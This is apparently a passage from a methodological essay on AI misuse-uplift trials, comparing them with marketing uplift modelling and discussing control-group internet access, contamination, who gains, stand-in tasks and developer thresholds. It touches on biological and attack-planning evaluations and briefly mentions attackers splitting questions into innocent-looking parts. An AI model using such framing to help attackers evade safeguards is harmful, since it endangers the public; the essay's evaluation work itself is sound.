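| 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 85% | 40% | 65% |

A task of middling difficulty is best for detecting an effect if AI multiplies everyone's odds of success, because doubling the odds raises a 50% success rate to 67% but a 6.6% rate to only 12%. It is the worst choice if AI adds the same number of percentage points whatever the task, because results vary most when about half of people succeed. The first pattern seems more plausible for general help and encouragement. The second column matters if AI supplies one missing piece without which hardly anyone could finish.

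### Describing what people do, or estimating an effect

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, doubt that trials like these should aim for statistical power at all. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience. All ten could use the internet, and five, chosen at random, could also use ChatGPT o1. The task, which took three days, was to make bacteria produce a particular protein, and participants had two attempts.

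On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. Laboratory tests then confirmed the protein for three people with ChatGPT and two without. The difference is 40 percentage points on the first count and 20 on the other two, and one person's result changes a group's success rate by 20 points. The method that Hong and colleagues used gives an interval of −31 to 60 points for the difference after two attempts.

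Staff also helped participants who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the success rates therefore don't show what novices can do alone. The help may well have raised the base rate and hidden some of ChatGPT's effect.

They draw two lessons from the pilot. One is that a good task should be so hard that few or none of the controls can finish it, since an easier task leaves little room for uplift. This is good advice for testing whether AI makes a nearly impossible task possible. In a trial the size of Active Site's, five successes with models would have been significant if no controls had completed the sequence. But only 6.6% of Active Site's controls succeeded, which is close to that ideal, and the trial still couldn't detect a doubling of the odds.

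Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They say that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, that success is too hard to measure, and that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They think researchers should instead record in detail where people go wrong and how they use the AI. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, for instance, it repeatedly told people to press red buttons that their equipment didn't have, an error that a success rate alone would not reveal. They suggest that instructions for operating equipment might therefore be a good place for safeguards.

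They still want large studies where possible and offer a rule of thumb based on an attacker's persistence. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, the model group should have at least 100 people, so that researchers can see uplift that happens 1% of the time. Even with 100 people, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no such case.

One reply is that people who make decisions about AI need an estimate of the effect. Paskov and colleagues report that uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about deployment and regulation, and some of those decisions are close to yes or no. Amazon, for example, retrained a model after Gupta and colleagues found in their attack-planning study that it exceeded a threshold. If researchers provide only descriptions, decision-makers will still have to assume some size for the effect, but with less information.

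Even an imprecise estimate can be useful. METR argues that the Active Site trial settled a major disagreement about what novices can do without AI, and that this would make a gain of, say, 15 points in a future trial easier to interpret. When Parry and colleagues showed the results to 65 of their forecasters, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which seems a sensible response to weak evidence.

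Researchers can still report the difference between the groups with its interval, even though Romero-Severson and colleagues are right that a significance test on ten people is pointless. They can also describe what happened during the trial. Active Site recorded its participants' conversations with the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues later used those records to identify several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift, which nobody could have predicted from the success counts of four and five alone.

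## Which internet should the control group have?

If researchers repeated the Active Site trial with the same tasks and models, they could get a different result because the control group would be searching a different web. A few years ago, "ordinary internet resources" meant web pages, videos and forums. Now a search engine may put an AI summary above its results, some of those results are AI-written, and anyone can open a free chatbot. Researchers have to decide how much of this the control group may use, and their choice can change the result as much as a better model would.

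The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 described very different control groups. Some studies limit the control group to basic search or tools without AI, while others give it human experts or other software. One interviewee pointed out that the control group always has some technology, and that people stop calling a tool AI once they are used to it. Programmers had autocomplete before they had the AI coding assistant Copilot, so a trial of Copilot may measure what it adds to autocomplete.

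### Three versions of the web

Suppose 34% of novices complete a task when they have a new model as well as the web. How much the model adds depends on what the control group may use:

| What the control group may use | Control group's success rate | Gain from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The web with all AI removed | 10% | 24 points |
| The web as people find it today | 18% | 16 points |
| The web plus the best model already available | 28% | 6 points |

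If the control group has no access to AI, the trial estimates how much better people do with this model than with no AI. A government deciding how much to spend on defences would want this figure, because it has to defend against everything attackers can now do, whichever company's model they use.

If the control group uses today's web, the trial estimates what people would gain by adding this model to the tools they already use. This is useful if a company plans to build the model into a phone, where it would reach many people who had never looked for an AI model. But the 18% is an average over people who ignore AI summaries and people who ask a chatbot everything, and it will change as the web does. Researchers also need to say whether the control group may use chatbots, because if so, it is no longer an internet-only control in the usual sense.

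If the control group can use the best available model, the trial estimates what one more release would add. A company deciding whether to release the model would want this figure, and so would a regulator deciding whether to stop it. The 28% may overstate how well people do now, since many of them wouldn't choose the best model or pay for it, but a determined attacker probably would.

Advertisers rarely face this choice, because people in a holdout still shop in the present market. The shoe shop wants to know whether to run its campaign again in a market that includes other shoe shops, so it has no reason to hide them from its holdout. The nearest equivalent in an uplift trial is a control group that can use today's web.

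Blocking chatbots is more like showing the holdout a charity ad, which keeps rivals' ads out of the slot. But a charity ad can make the shoe ad look less effective than it is, whereas blocking a rival's chatbot makes the new model look more useful than it would be to someone who can use that chatbot.

### Taking AI out of the web

Active Site tried to give its control group a web without AI. Participants worked on laptops and phones the researchers supplied, and filters on the devices and the network blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Hong and colleagues report that the control group could still use search engines, reverse image search, Wikipedia, YouTube, research databases and online textbooks. The researchers also told participants not to study the tasks at home, where the filters didn't apply.

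Filters like these can block AI tools, but they can't reliably remove text written with AI, because a forum answer copied from a chatbot looks much like any other answer. Researchers could limit the control group to pages published before a certain date, but that would also remove everything people have written without AI since then.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. Their study was based on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published research by running the original code. Five people with master's degrees in data science tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with an AI agent and 25 without. In the sessions without the agent, participants could read documentation and programming forums but could not use generative AI, and they added "-ai" to every search to turn off Google's AI summaries.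 These sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as those with the agent.

This method depends on people remembering to type the extra characters for up to three hours. That was reasonable to ask of these five, who co-wrote the study, but it would be riskier with paid strangers. Nadgir and colleagues allowed older, non-generative autocomplete. Their factor of 2.11 is therefore relative to programming before AI assistants, and someone who already used a slightly older agent would probably have gained less.

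Anthropic sets its baseline by date instead of listing banned tools. Its 2026 document on Claude Mythos Preview measures uplift against what people could achieve with "tools available in 2023, when AI models were much less capable". That isn't quite a web without AI, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both public in 2023. *STREAM (ChemBio)* treats "2023 level online resources" as a way to keep AI's influence out of the control group, which suggests at least some researchers read the phrase as excluding chatbots. The ambiguity may not matter much in biology, since OpenAI's trial found only small, statistically insignificant gains from GPT-4.

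A bigger difficulty is that nobody can give participants the web of 2023. *STREAM (ChemBio)* noted in 2025 that parts of the internet already looked fairly different, and suggested that researchers might have to bar the control group from certain search engines and websites. The participants have changed too. Someone who has spent three years asking chatbots for answers may be out of practice at searching, or may have learned from the chatbots what to search for.

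### The internet also has people on it

Active Site's control group also could not ask other people for help online, as ordinary internet users can. Participants could read forums, question-and-answer sites and social media, but could not post, comment or vote. Hong and colleagues banned chatrooms, messaging apps and email too, because they wanted to know how novices would do without anyone's help.

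The ban applied to both groups, so it didn't make the comparison unfair, but it made the control group's internet poorer than the real one in a way that favoured the models. A chatbot can answer questions from someone who is stuck, which is one of its main advantages over a web page. A stranger on a biology forum can do the same, but in this trial only the participants with models could get this kind of help.

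Suppose that being able to ask people would raise the success rate from 10% to 16% without AI, but only from 34% to 35% with the new model. The model's gain would then be 19 points instead of 24. The 24-point figure is right for an attacker who works alone and won't risk asking strangers suspicious questions, but too large for one willing to ask for help, perhaps by breaking the problem into innocent-looking parts.

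The ban probably made the models look more useful, so it can't easily explain why the trial found no significant uplift on its main outcome. Secret AI use by the control group would have made the models look less useful.

### When people in the control group use AI anyway

In a drug trial, the control group usually can't get the drug. One of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected much more cheating in AI trials, especially those with an internet-only control, because participants can easily get the product the researchers are testing. They may use it at home after a session. Control participants can also get a model's advice without using a chatbot, if someone with access passes it on over lunch.

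Contamination of this kind raises the base rate and shrinks the measured difference. Let p₀ be the success rate without AI and p₁ the rate with the model. Suppose a share c of the control group uses AI, and that doing so gives them a fraction f of the model's full benefit. The control group's success rate is then

p₀ + c × f × (p₁ − p₀)

and subtracting this from p₁ gives

measured difference = (1 − c × f) × (p₁ − p₀)

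If a quarter of the control group secretly gets the model's full benefit, the control group's success rate rises from the earlier 10% to 16%, while the treatment group's stays at 34%. The difference falls from 24 points to 18, and the ratio falls proportionally more, from 3.4 to about 2.1. If researchers know c and f, they can recover the 24 points by dividing the measured difference by 1 − c × f, but this widens the confidence interval in the same proportion. The formula assumes that the control participants who use AI are typical of their group. If they are the people AI would help most, the difference shrinks by more.

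The formula also applies when AI reaches everyone in the control group. If search summaries gave the whole group a third of the model's benefit, c would be 1, f would be one third, and the group's success rate would be 18%, which is the rate in the table for today's web. Whether AI summaries count as contamination depends on the reference condition. They do if the control group is meant to have no AI, but they are part of the base rate if the reference is today's web.

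In Active Site's exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control group reported using AI occasionally, in at most a quarter of their sessions. Even if all four had received the models' full benefit, c × f would be 0.05, and a true gain of 10 points would have shown up as 9.5. Some participants may not have admitted to breaking the rules. But even if 20 of the 76 had used AI and got half the benefit, the gain of about 15 points that forecasters expected would have shown up as 13, whereas the trial found −1.4.

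Hong and colleagues report that leaving out the four AI users in the control group changed none of their conclusions. Only five people in that group completed the main sequence of tasks, so leaving out the four would have mattered most if all of them were among those five. Even then, the control group's completions would have fallen from 5 of 76 to 1 of 72, compared with 4 of 77 in the AI group. The difference between the groups would have moved from −1.4 to 3.8 percentage points, but the P value on the researchers' own test would still have been about 0.2.

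Researchers can make contamination less likely, or at least measure it. The interviewees suggested locked-down laptops, network blocks, and separate rooms or schedules for the two groups. They also suggested an amnesty after the trial, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty. This should give a better estimate of c than a survey in which participants fear they might lose their pay if they admit it.

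Some interviewees would remove people who break the rules, which is riskier. Those people may be struggling or unusually determined, so removing them, like excluding dropouts, could leave two groups that are no longer comparable. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and report the results without the rule-breakers separately, as Hong and colleagues did.

Two features that make a trial more realistic also make contamination worse. Paying participants for success can bring their motivation closer to an attacker's, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Running the trial for eight weeks instead of an afternoon makes it more like a real project, but it also gives the control group many more chances to use a chatbot at home.

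### Small steps and a large total

The choice of reference condition matters even more when researchers test one model after another. Suppose 10% of people succeed with the tools of 2023, and three successive models then raise the rate:

| Tools | Success rate | Gain over the previous row | Gain over 2023 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 tools | 10% | – | – |
| First model | 20% | 10 points | 10 points |
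| Second model | 28% | 8 points | 18 points |
| Third model | 34% | 6 points | 24 points |

The success rate has more than tripled, but researchers who compare each model only with the one before it will report gains of 10, 8 and 6 points, which look modest and seem to be tailing off. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this the "boiling frog" problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes a similar "ratcheting" effect when developers judge a model's test scores against those of other models, without a human comparison group.

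Small steps are also easier to miss. With 77 people per group and a standard two-sided test, a trial would detect the full 24-point gain about 96% of the time, but the 6-point gain only about 13% of the time. If a company ran a separate trial of that size for each of the three steps, it would have roughly a 40% chance of finding no significant gain in any of them. It could then truthfully say that no model had shown significant uplift over its predecessor.

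These are good reasons to keep a fixed comparison point such as 2023, but the main objection is that the gain over 2023 is little help in deciding what any one company should do. If the third model's developer holds it back, people can still use the second, so their success rate falls only from 34% to 28%. A later, weaker model that raised the success rate to 25% would show a gain of 15 points over 2023, even though it would add nothing for anyone who can already use the second model.

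A fixed reference point is also hard to maintain. The interviewee who described the "boiling frog" problem also warned that the same people might perform differently six months later because they had become more familiar with language models. Researchers therefore can't save money by reusing an old control group's success rate. They need to recruit new people under the old rules each time, and those people will have had more experience with AI than the previous group.

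The case for a moving comparison point follows from the idea of marginal risk, since withholding a model achieves little if people can get an equally good one elsewhere. But that depends on how much the alternative helps people who would misuse it. Suppose 28% of them succeed with a rival model when its safeguards are off, but only 15% succeed with the public version. A new open model that raises success to 34% would then add 19 points over the public version, compared with 6 over the version without safeguards. The control group should therefore have the rival model with the same safeguards the public gets.

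Alternatives can also disappear, since a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers or give it better safeguards. Nobody can recall an open model, so it might add nothing today but a lot next year, once the alternatives have become harder to misuse.

The moving comparison has another weakness when several companies rely on it. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and each model brings people from 10% to 34%. Each company can correctly report that its own model adds nothing, because the other's is available. But together the models have added 24 points, which would be lost if both were withdrawn. So the moving comparison suits someone who controls a single model, while a government that can set rules for all of them needs the fixed one.

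A single trial can provide both figures if it has three groups. Anthropic's protocol trial had an internet-only group and groups with an older and a newer model, but the text of the report leaves out the internet-only group's average, so readers can see the size of the latest step more easily than the total. The ideal summary of the example above would be "24 points more than with 2023 tools, 6 of them new".

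Anthropic doesn't use the 2023 comparison throughout the same document. In the exercise where biologists planned an imaginary catastrophe, it would have considered the result notable only if a plan was workable, the model had greatly helped with it, and the results were distinguishable from those of earlier models. Under the third condition, a dangerous plan might not count if the previous model had already helped someone write one just as good. That condition made no difference this time, because no plan met the other two. It could matter for later models, once their predecessors can help people write plans that meet the first two.

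### What researchers should disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets requirements for reporting benchmarks, but its advice on uplift trials is only preliminary. When developers compare a model with people who took a benchmark test, they must report how much time and what resources those people had. For uplift trials, it advises reporting what the researchers did to prevent contamination and rule-breaking, any notable cases, and how these may have affected the results. This includes physical contamination in shared laboratories, where one person's mistake can ruin another's samples.

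The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues want researchers to describe the tools or ways of working that the model replaces, and to choose a comparison that fits the decision the trial is meant to inform. Some also want standard sets of tools for common settings, so that different trials can use the same reference condition. That would make results much easier to compare, but each set would need a date and regular revision, because what "search engine" covers changes every year.

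Active Site's disclosure of its control group's internet access is a good model. Hong and colleagues list each type of website, say whether the control group could use it, read it without posting, or not open it at all, and give their reasons. Readers can tell from this that the control group had the web of summer 2025 without chatbots, AI search summaries or contact with other people. Anthropic describes the control group in its protocol trial simply as "internet-only", so readers can't tell whether AI summaries appeared in the group's search results.

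Researchers should also report what share of the control group used AI and how often, not just that the rules forbade it. Readers can then put those figures into the formula and judge how much of the difference contamination could have hidden.

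## Who gains from the model, and do they resemble people who would misuse it?

Even if researchers give the control group the right version of the internet, an uplift trial produces an average effect across all participants. That average doesn't show who gained from the model or whether they resemble the people who would misuse it. Marketers have worked on a version of this problem since the 1990s, because an advertiser who knows which customers an ad persuades can stop paying to reach the others.

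### Four kinds of customer

Radcliffe and Surry, in *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees* (2011), describe a mailing that US Bank sent to its customers. Mailing everyone was profitable. The bank then mailed only the 30% of customers whom a standard model rated most likely to buy, and gained almost no extra sales, because these people would have bought anyway. An uplift model, which predicts how much the mailing changes each customer's chance of buying, picked a different 30%. Mailing them brought in 90% of the extra sales from mailing everyone. Radcliffe and Surry helped develop commercial software for this, so they had an interest in the result.

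Stochastic Solutions' *Generating Incremental Sales* (2007), a white paper from Radcliffe's consultancy, divides customers into four kinds according to what they would do with and without the ad. The same division works for success on a task:

| Marketing name | Buys if shown the ad | Buys if not shown it | Counterpart in an uplift trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadable | Yes | No | Succeeds only with the model |
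| Sure Thing | Yes | Yes | Succeeds either way |
| Lost Cause | No | No | Fails either way |
| Sleeping Dog | No | Yes | Succeeds only without the model |

As with any individual effect, nobody can tell which kind a particular person is, but the four kinds do explain what the subtraction measures. Let h be the share of people who succeed only with the model, s the share who succeed either way, and d the share who succeed only without it. The success rates with and without the model are then

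p₁ = h + s and p₀ = s + d

and subtracting one from the other gives

p₁ − p₀ = h − d

As with an ad, the result is a net figure: the share of people the model helped minus the share it hindered.

### How many people the model could have helped

A bigger trial wouldn't separate h from d. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) describes a website where each of two page designs gets clicks from half the users who see it. Switching designs may affect nobody, or it may make half the users start clicking and the other half stop. Kallus proves that even unlimited data can't show which is true, except in special cases, such as when everyone with the same characteristics has the same outcome.

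The two success rates do set limits, though. Since h = p₁ − s, the share helped is largest when the share who succeed either way is smallest. That share can't be larger than either success rate. It also can't be smaller than p₁ + p₀ − 1, because if 70% of people succeed with the model and 60% without it, at least 30% must do both. Putting these two limits in place of s gives

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ h ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

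In words, the model can't have helped more people than succeeded with it, or more than would have failed without it.

In the Active Site trial, 68.8% of people with models succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of people without. The share who would have succeeded only with a model is therefore between 13.5% and 44.7%. (The unrounded counts give 13.6% for the lower limit, which is the difference reported earlier.) The share hindered is 13.5 points less than the share helped, so it is between zero and 31.2%. The table shows three of the possibilities:

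| Kind of participant | Nobody hindered | Outcomes unrelated | As many hindered as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds only with a model | 13.5% | 30.8% | 44.7% |
| Succeeds either way | 55.3% | 38.0% | 24.1% |
| Fails either way | 31.2% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Succeeds only without a model | 0% | 17.3% | 31.2% |

All three columns fit the trial's success rates equally well. The last is hard to believe, because it requires that everyone who would have failed without a model succeeds with one, and that more than half of those who would have succeeded without it fail. The middle column assumes that how someone would do with a model is independent of how they would do without one. In practice, careful and patient people probably do better either way. If so, the share helped is at most 30.8%.

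That is a reasonable guess, but Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, warn against relying on assumptions about how the two outcomes are related, because no data can test them. They prefer to narrow the limits with information about the participants. Suppose a test before the trial had split people into two equal halves:

| | Success without a model | Success with a model | Share helped |
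|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scorers | 90.0% | 95.0% | 5.0% to 10.0% |
| Lower scorers | 20.6% | 42.6% | 22.0% to 42.6% |
| Everyone | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5% to 26.3% |

The overall success rates haven't changed, but the upper limit has fallen from 44.7% to 26.3%. Liang and Wu prove that dividing people more finely never widens the limits and that the best division needs only four groups, but finding those groups takes a lot of data. Calculating the limits this way also assumes the success rates are exact, when in a trial of 153 people they are only estimates. The confidence interval for the difference in this task includes zero, so the true lower limit could also be zero.

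### How a model can make someone fail

Marketing does drive some customers away. Radcliffe and Surry report that when a mobile phone company ran a campaign to keep its customers, the share who left rose from 9% to 10%. When the company targeted only a 30% segment picked by an uplift model, the share fell below 8%. For every hundred customers in the whole base, the campaign therefore kept a net total of more than one within that segment and drove away more than two outside it. Contacting unhappy customers can remind them that they wanted to leave.

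A language model is more likely to hinder people by being wrong. When participants in the Active Site trial had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues found that people with models first requested materials sooner than the control group, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Someone who would have found a correct list on a supplier's website may instead have trusted a chatbot's wrong one and taken days to discover the mistake. The model group succeeded slightly less often on this task (16% against 18%). The models may have hindered a few more people than they helped, but chance could easily explain so small a gap.

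Subtracting the attackers a model's errors stop from the ones it helps can understate the risk, because attackers can learn when to ignore the model and newer models may make fewer mistakes. If everyone used a model only when it helped them, the success rate would be p₀ + h instead of p₁. For the cell task, p₀ + h could be anywhere from 68.8% to 100%. A small difference in success rates is therefore more worrying when it hides large gains and large losses than when there are hardly any losses, but the success rates alone can't distinguish the two cases.

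### Whose average it is

The shoe shop tests its ad on its own customers and will show its next ad to the same sort of people, so its results don't need to apply to anyone else. Misuse researchers need their results to apply to people outside the trial, and random assignment only makes the groups within a trial comparable with each other. The researchers can't recruit people who are planning an attack, so they use students, professionals or scientists. Paskov and colleagues note that these participants' motives and constraints differ from those of real attackers. Cost can also rule out the right people. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted to study lawyers using AI, but recruited law students because lawyers' time was too expensive.

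Active Site advertised for participants around Boston, at universities, on social media and at community events. Half of its recruits came from the biological sciences. The 127 who took a nonverbal reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a general average of 100. On the cell task, each additional standard deviation in test score nearly doubled the odds of success, so more typical beginners would probably have done worse, with or without models.

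Their motivation was also different. Participants earned an hourly wage and a completion bonus, and on average they came to 37 of the 39 sessions. An attacker might give up sooner or keep trying for years, and it isn't obvious which would make a model more useful. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 10% chance of success without a model and a 20% chance with one, whatever happened on earlier attempts:

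| Attempts | Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 5 | 41% | 67% | 26 points |
| 20 | 88% | 99% | 11 points |

The model helps moderately persistent people most. A very persistent person would probably succeed eventually without it, though the model would still save them time.

People also differ in their skill with AI. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably gain little from it, but might succeed at the same task after six months of practice. Researchers can train all participants, recruit only skilled users, or balance the groups by experience. None of these methods shows how well people will use the model in a few years. Another interviewee said that people deciding whether a release is safe often want to know this.

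### Why a few capable people can matter more than the average

The four kinds treat each person's result as fixed, but Stochastic Solutions also describes a "soft" version in which everyone has one probability of buying with the ad and another without it. In these terms, a model that adds five percentage points to everyone's chance of success would produce the same average result as one that takes 5% of people from no chance to certain success and does nothing for the rest. The expected number of successful attacks would also be the same if attackers were a random sample of participants, but they aren't, and the people the second model helps may be overrepresented among them.

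Suppose 90% of a trial's participants are beginners who gain 2 points from a model, and 10% have some training and gain 32. The trial's average is

(0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 32) = 5 points

If 40% of attackers have that training, the average gain among attackers is

(0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 32) = 14 points

Researchers can reweight a trial's results this way if they have an estimate of who the attackers are and if trained volunteers respond to the model as trained attackers would. They can't reweight for a kind of person the trial didn't include. Paskov and colleagues warn that policy decisions often depend more on rare or hostile behaviour than on average effects, so readers who don't know whom a trial recruited can easily draw conclusions about the wrong people.

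### What the subgroup results can show

Hong and colleagues checked whether the models helped some participants more than others, but only on the cell task, because too few people succeeded at most of the other tasks. They found no clear differences by reasoning score, biology experience or previous use of language models. If anything, the estimated benefit was smaller for people with more experience in biology or with AI.

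These results are too imprecise to show that the models helped everyone equally. With each standard deviation increase in previous AI experience, the estimated odds ratio for having models was multiplied by 0.57, with an interval from 0.28 to 1.16. So the benefit could have shrunk sharply as experience increased, or grown slightly. Participants also rated their own AI experience, and people who use chatbots often aren't necessarily good at using them.

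By a rough calculation, the trial could reliably detect only large differences in the model's effect between groups of participants. The standard error of the overall 13.6-point difference is about 8 points. If researchers split the participants into equal halves and compare the model's effect in each, the standard error doubles to about 16 points. The two estimated effects would have to be at least 30 points apart to reach statistical significance, and the true effects would have to be about 44 points apart for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

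Marketers use much larger samples. Radcliffe and Surry's rule of thumb for uplift modelling is that the overall uplift multiplied by the number of people in each group should be at least 500. For the cell task, that product is about 10, and reaching 500 would have taken roughly 3,700 people in each group, nearly 50 times as many as the trial had. The rule is for models that search through many customer characteristics, so it is stricter than necessary for a few comparisons chosen in advance, but even those would need far more people than a laboratory trial can usually recruit.

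The trial can't show anything about experts either, because its participants were all beginners. They averaged between 4 and 5 on a 30-point scale of biology experience. We can learn little about someone who has worked in a laboratory for years by comparing people who scored 2 with people who scored 8.

### Do novices or experts matter more?

Some biosecurity researchers think that trials with novices study the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they should be able to use a model's new abilities long before novices can. If companies wait for novices to succeed before adding safeguards, the warning may come years late. Two past attacks lend this view some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and a senior biodefence researcher was probably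 behind the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States.

The reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill huge numbers of people if they could. That is 300 of the 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 of the roughly 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. Even if a model raised those experts' chance of success from zero to 100%, it would add only 0.2 successful attacks on average. Raising the novices' chance by 0.07 percentage points would add as many, and a trial the size of Active Site's could not detect so small a gain.

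That arithmetic assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to attack, and that each successful attack does equal harm. The historical cases give reason to doubt both assumptions, but there are too few of them to provide better numbers. The arithmetic also assumes that novices gain something from the model. If the model is still too unreliable to get any novice through the whole process, it helps only the experts, however many novices there are.

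The two arguments are compatible because one is about who becomes dangerous first and the other is about how many people eventually do. Trials with trained people would give the earlier warning, but trials with novices are still needed to find out when the number of capable people might rise sharply.

People labeled "expert" also differ widely in how much they can gain. The model can't raise the success rate of someone who could already complete the task, and in the limits above the share helped can't exceed 1 − p₀. The largest gains may therefore be among people with some training who lack one or two things the task requires. Existing trials don't settle this. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts' written answers improved more than students' did, while in the cyber trial by Aguirre and colleagues, novices gained more than trained participants on the easiest challenge. Most of these gains were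 not statistically significant.

Trained people are harder to study because they differ so much. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order. This compares each expert with themselves, but it has the carry-over problem described earlier. It also can't show which of the four kinds a person is, because the tasks are different and luck affects the results of both.

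### From the task to the harm

A shoe shop can measure the sales it wants, but a misuse trial can't measure the outcome that matters, so it uses a stand-in, such as a written plan or a harmless laboratory procedure. Active Site's tasks left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Participants did the steps as separate tasks, and the researchers simplified some of them. Hong and colleagues therefore caution that the results don't show whether participants could have carried out a complete project by themselves.

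The gap can be written as a formula. Assume that nobody can cause the harm without first being able to do the stand-in task. Let q₁ be the chance that someone who succeeds at the task with the model goes on to cause harm, and q₀ the same chance without the model. For a fixed number of people trying, the change in the share who cause harm is

p₁q₁ − p₀q₀

A gain on the task increases harm only if q₁ ÷ q₀ is greater than p₀ ÷ p₁. For the cell task, p₀ ÷ p₁ is about 0.8, so people who succeed with a model would have to be more than about 80% as likely to complete the remaining steps as people who succeed without one.

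q₁ and q₀ might not be equal. Someone who completed one procedure with a model's help may understand it less well than someone who did it unaided, and so get stuck at the next. Advertisers have the same problem when a lift in site visits brings a smaller lift in purchases. But a model may also help with the later steps, in which case q₁ could be higher than q₀ and the trial would understate the increase in harm.

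The formula also assumes that a gain on the safe task carries over to the dangerous one. The gain may not carry over if the real materials are harder to obtain, if the model's safeguards allow the safe request but block the dangerous one, or if attackers can skip the step, for example by buying something that participants had to make.

Even if the gain carries over completely, it can be smaller in percentage points for a whole attack than for one stage. Suppose an attack has four independent stages and people have a 50% chance of completing each, so 6.25% complete all four. If a model raises the chance at one stage to 70%, a trial of that stage would find a gain of 20 points, but the rate for the whole attack would rise by only 2.5 points, to 8.75%. Both rates rise by a factor of 1.4. If these people can't complete one of the other stages, the gain for the whole attack is zero.

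When a trial measures a single stage of a process, the difference can greatly overstate the effect on the whole, and the ratio is the better guide, provided the other stages stay the same. This is an exception to good advice from marketing, which is to act on the difference. Radcliffe and Surry say they know of no plausible case for acting on a ratio instead, because "money is additive", but they add that this applies when one measures the true outcome.

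A result of zero uplift on a stand-in task is no easier to interpret. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that researchers have to limit the routes they study to make a trial feasible, so finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on others. A trial that tests only laboratory work, for example, could find no uplift even if the model helps a lot with planning.

The interviewees suggest asking experts and decision-makers before a trial how well its task represents the real threat, and recording in advance what they think each result would imply. This would stop people from deciding that a task was unrealistic only after seeing a result they dislike, but it can't show that the task is a good stand-in for the threat. Advertisers can check whether site visits predict purchases by measuring both in hundreds of experiments, but misuse researchers can't run the equivalent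 check because they would need to count real attacks.

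## How large must the difference be to change a decision?

The shoe shop can decide whether to repeat its campaign by comparing the profit from the extra purchases with the cost of the campaign. If each of the 400 extra purchases brings in $30 of profit, the campaign earned $12,000. If the campaign cost $10,000, it needed about 333 extra purchases to break even, or a difference of about 0.33 percentage points. The campaign's cost and the profit per sale determine that threshold, so the shop doesn't have to choose one. A wrong decision costs a few thousand dollars, and the shop can reverse it next month.

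An AI developer can't work out a break-even point this way. The harm from misuse falls mostly on other people. Its size depends on how many people attempt an attack and how much damage a successful attack does, and a trial measures neither. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) concludes that confident numerical estimates of this risk, or of the expected damage, are not currently feasible. Developers therefore choose their thresholds by judgement and mostly express them in words.

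### Thresholds without numbers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. The baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI won't release a model with this rating without strong safeguards. An internal advisory group decides whether a model meets the threshold, using test results and "holistic judgment", and the company's leadership can overrule the group.

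OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, as long as it announces the change, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. The fixed 2021 baseline therefore determines whether a model needs safeguards, but rivals' releases can affect how strong those safeguards have to be.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for new ones. A model crosses the first threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. Anthropic gives no figure for "significantly".

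Until May 2026, the threshold for new weapons also referred to significant help, but for better-resourced groups. Anthropic admitted in its document on Claude Mythos Preview that, read literally, this wording covered many existing models, because they make such groups more productive in general. It revised the threshold the following month. A model now crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote explains that "otherwise" could mean, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the 2023 baseline for this threshold does include chatbots.

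OpenAI's wording is also due to change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said in August its framework no longer fits the systems it is building.

### Amazon's rule

Amazon has gone further than either company in quantifying such terms. Gupta and colleagues define material uplift as how much the model increases an attacker's capability beyond what is possible with other public tools, such as ordinary internet search, published literature and community forums.

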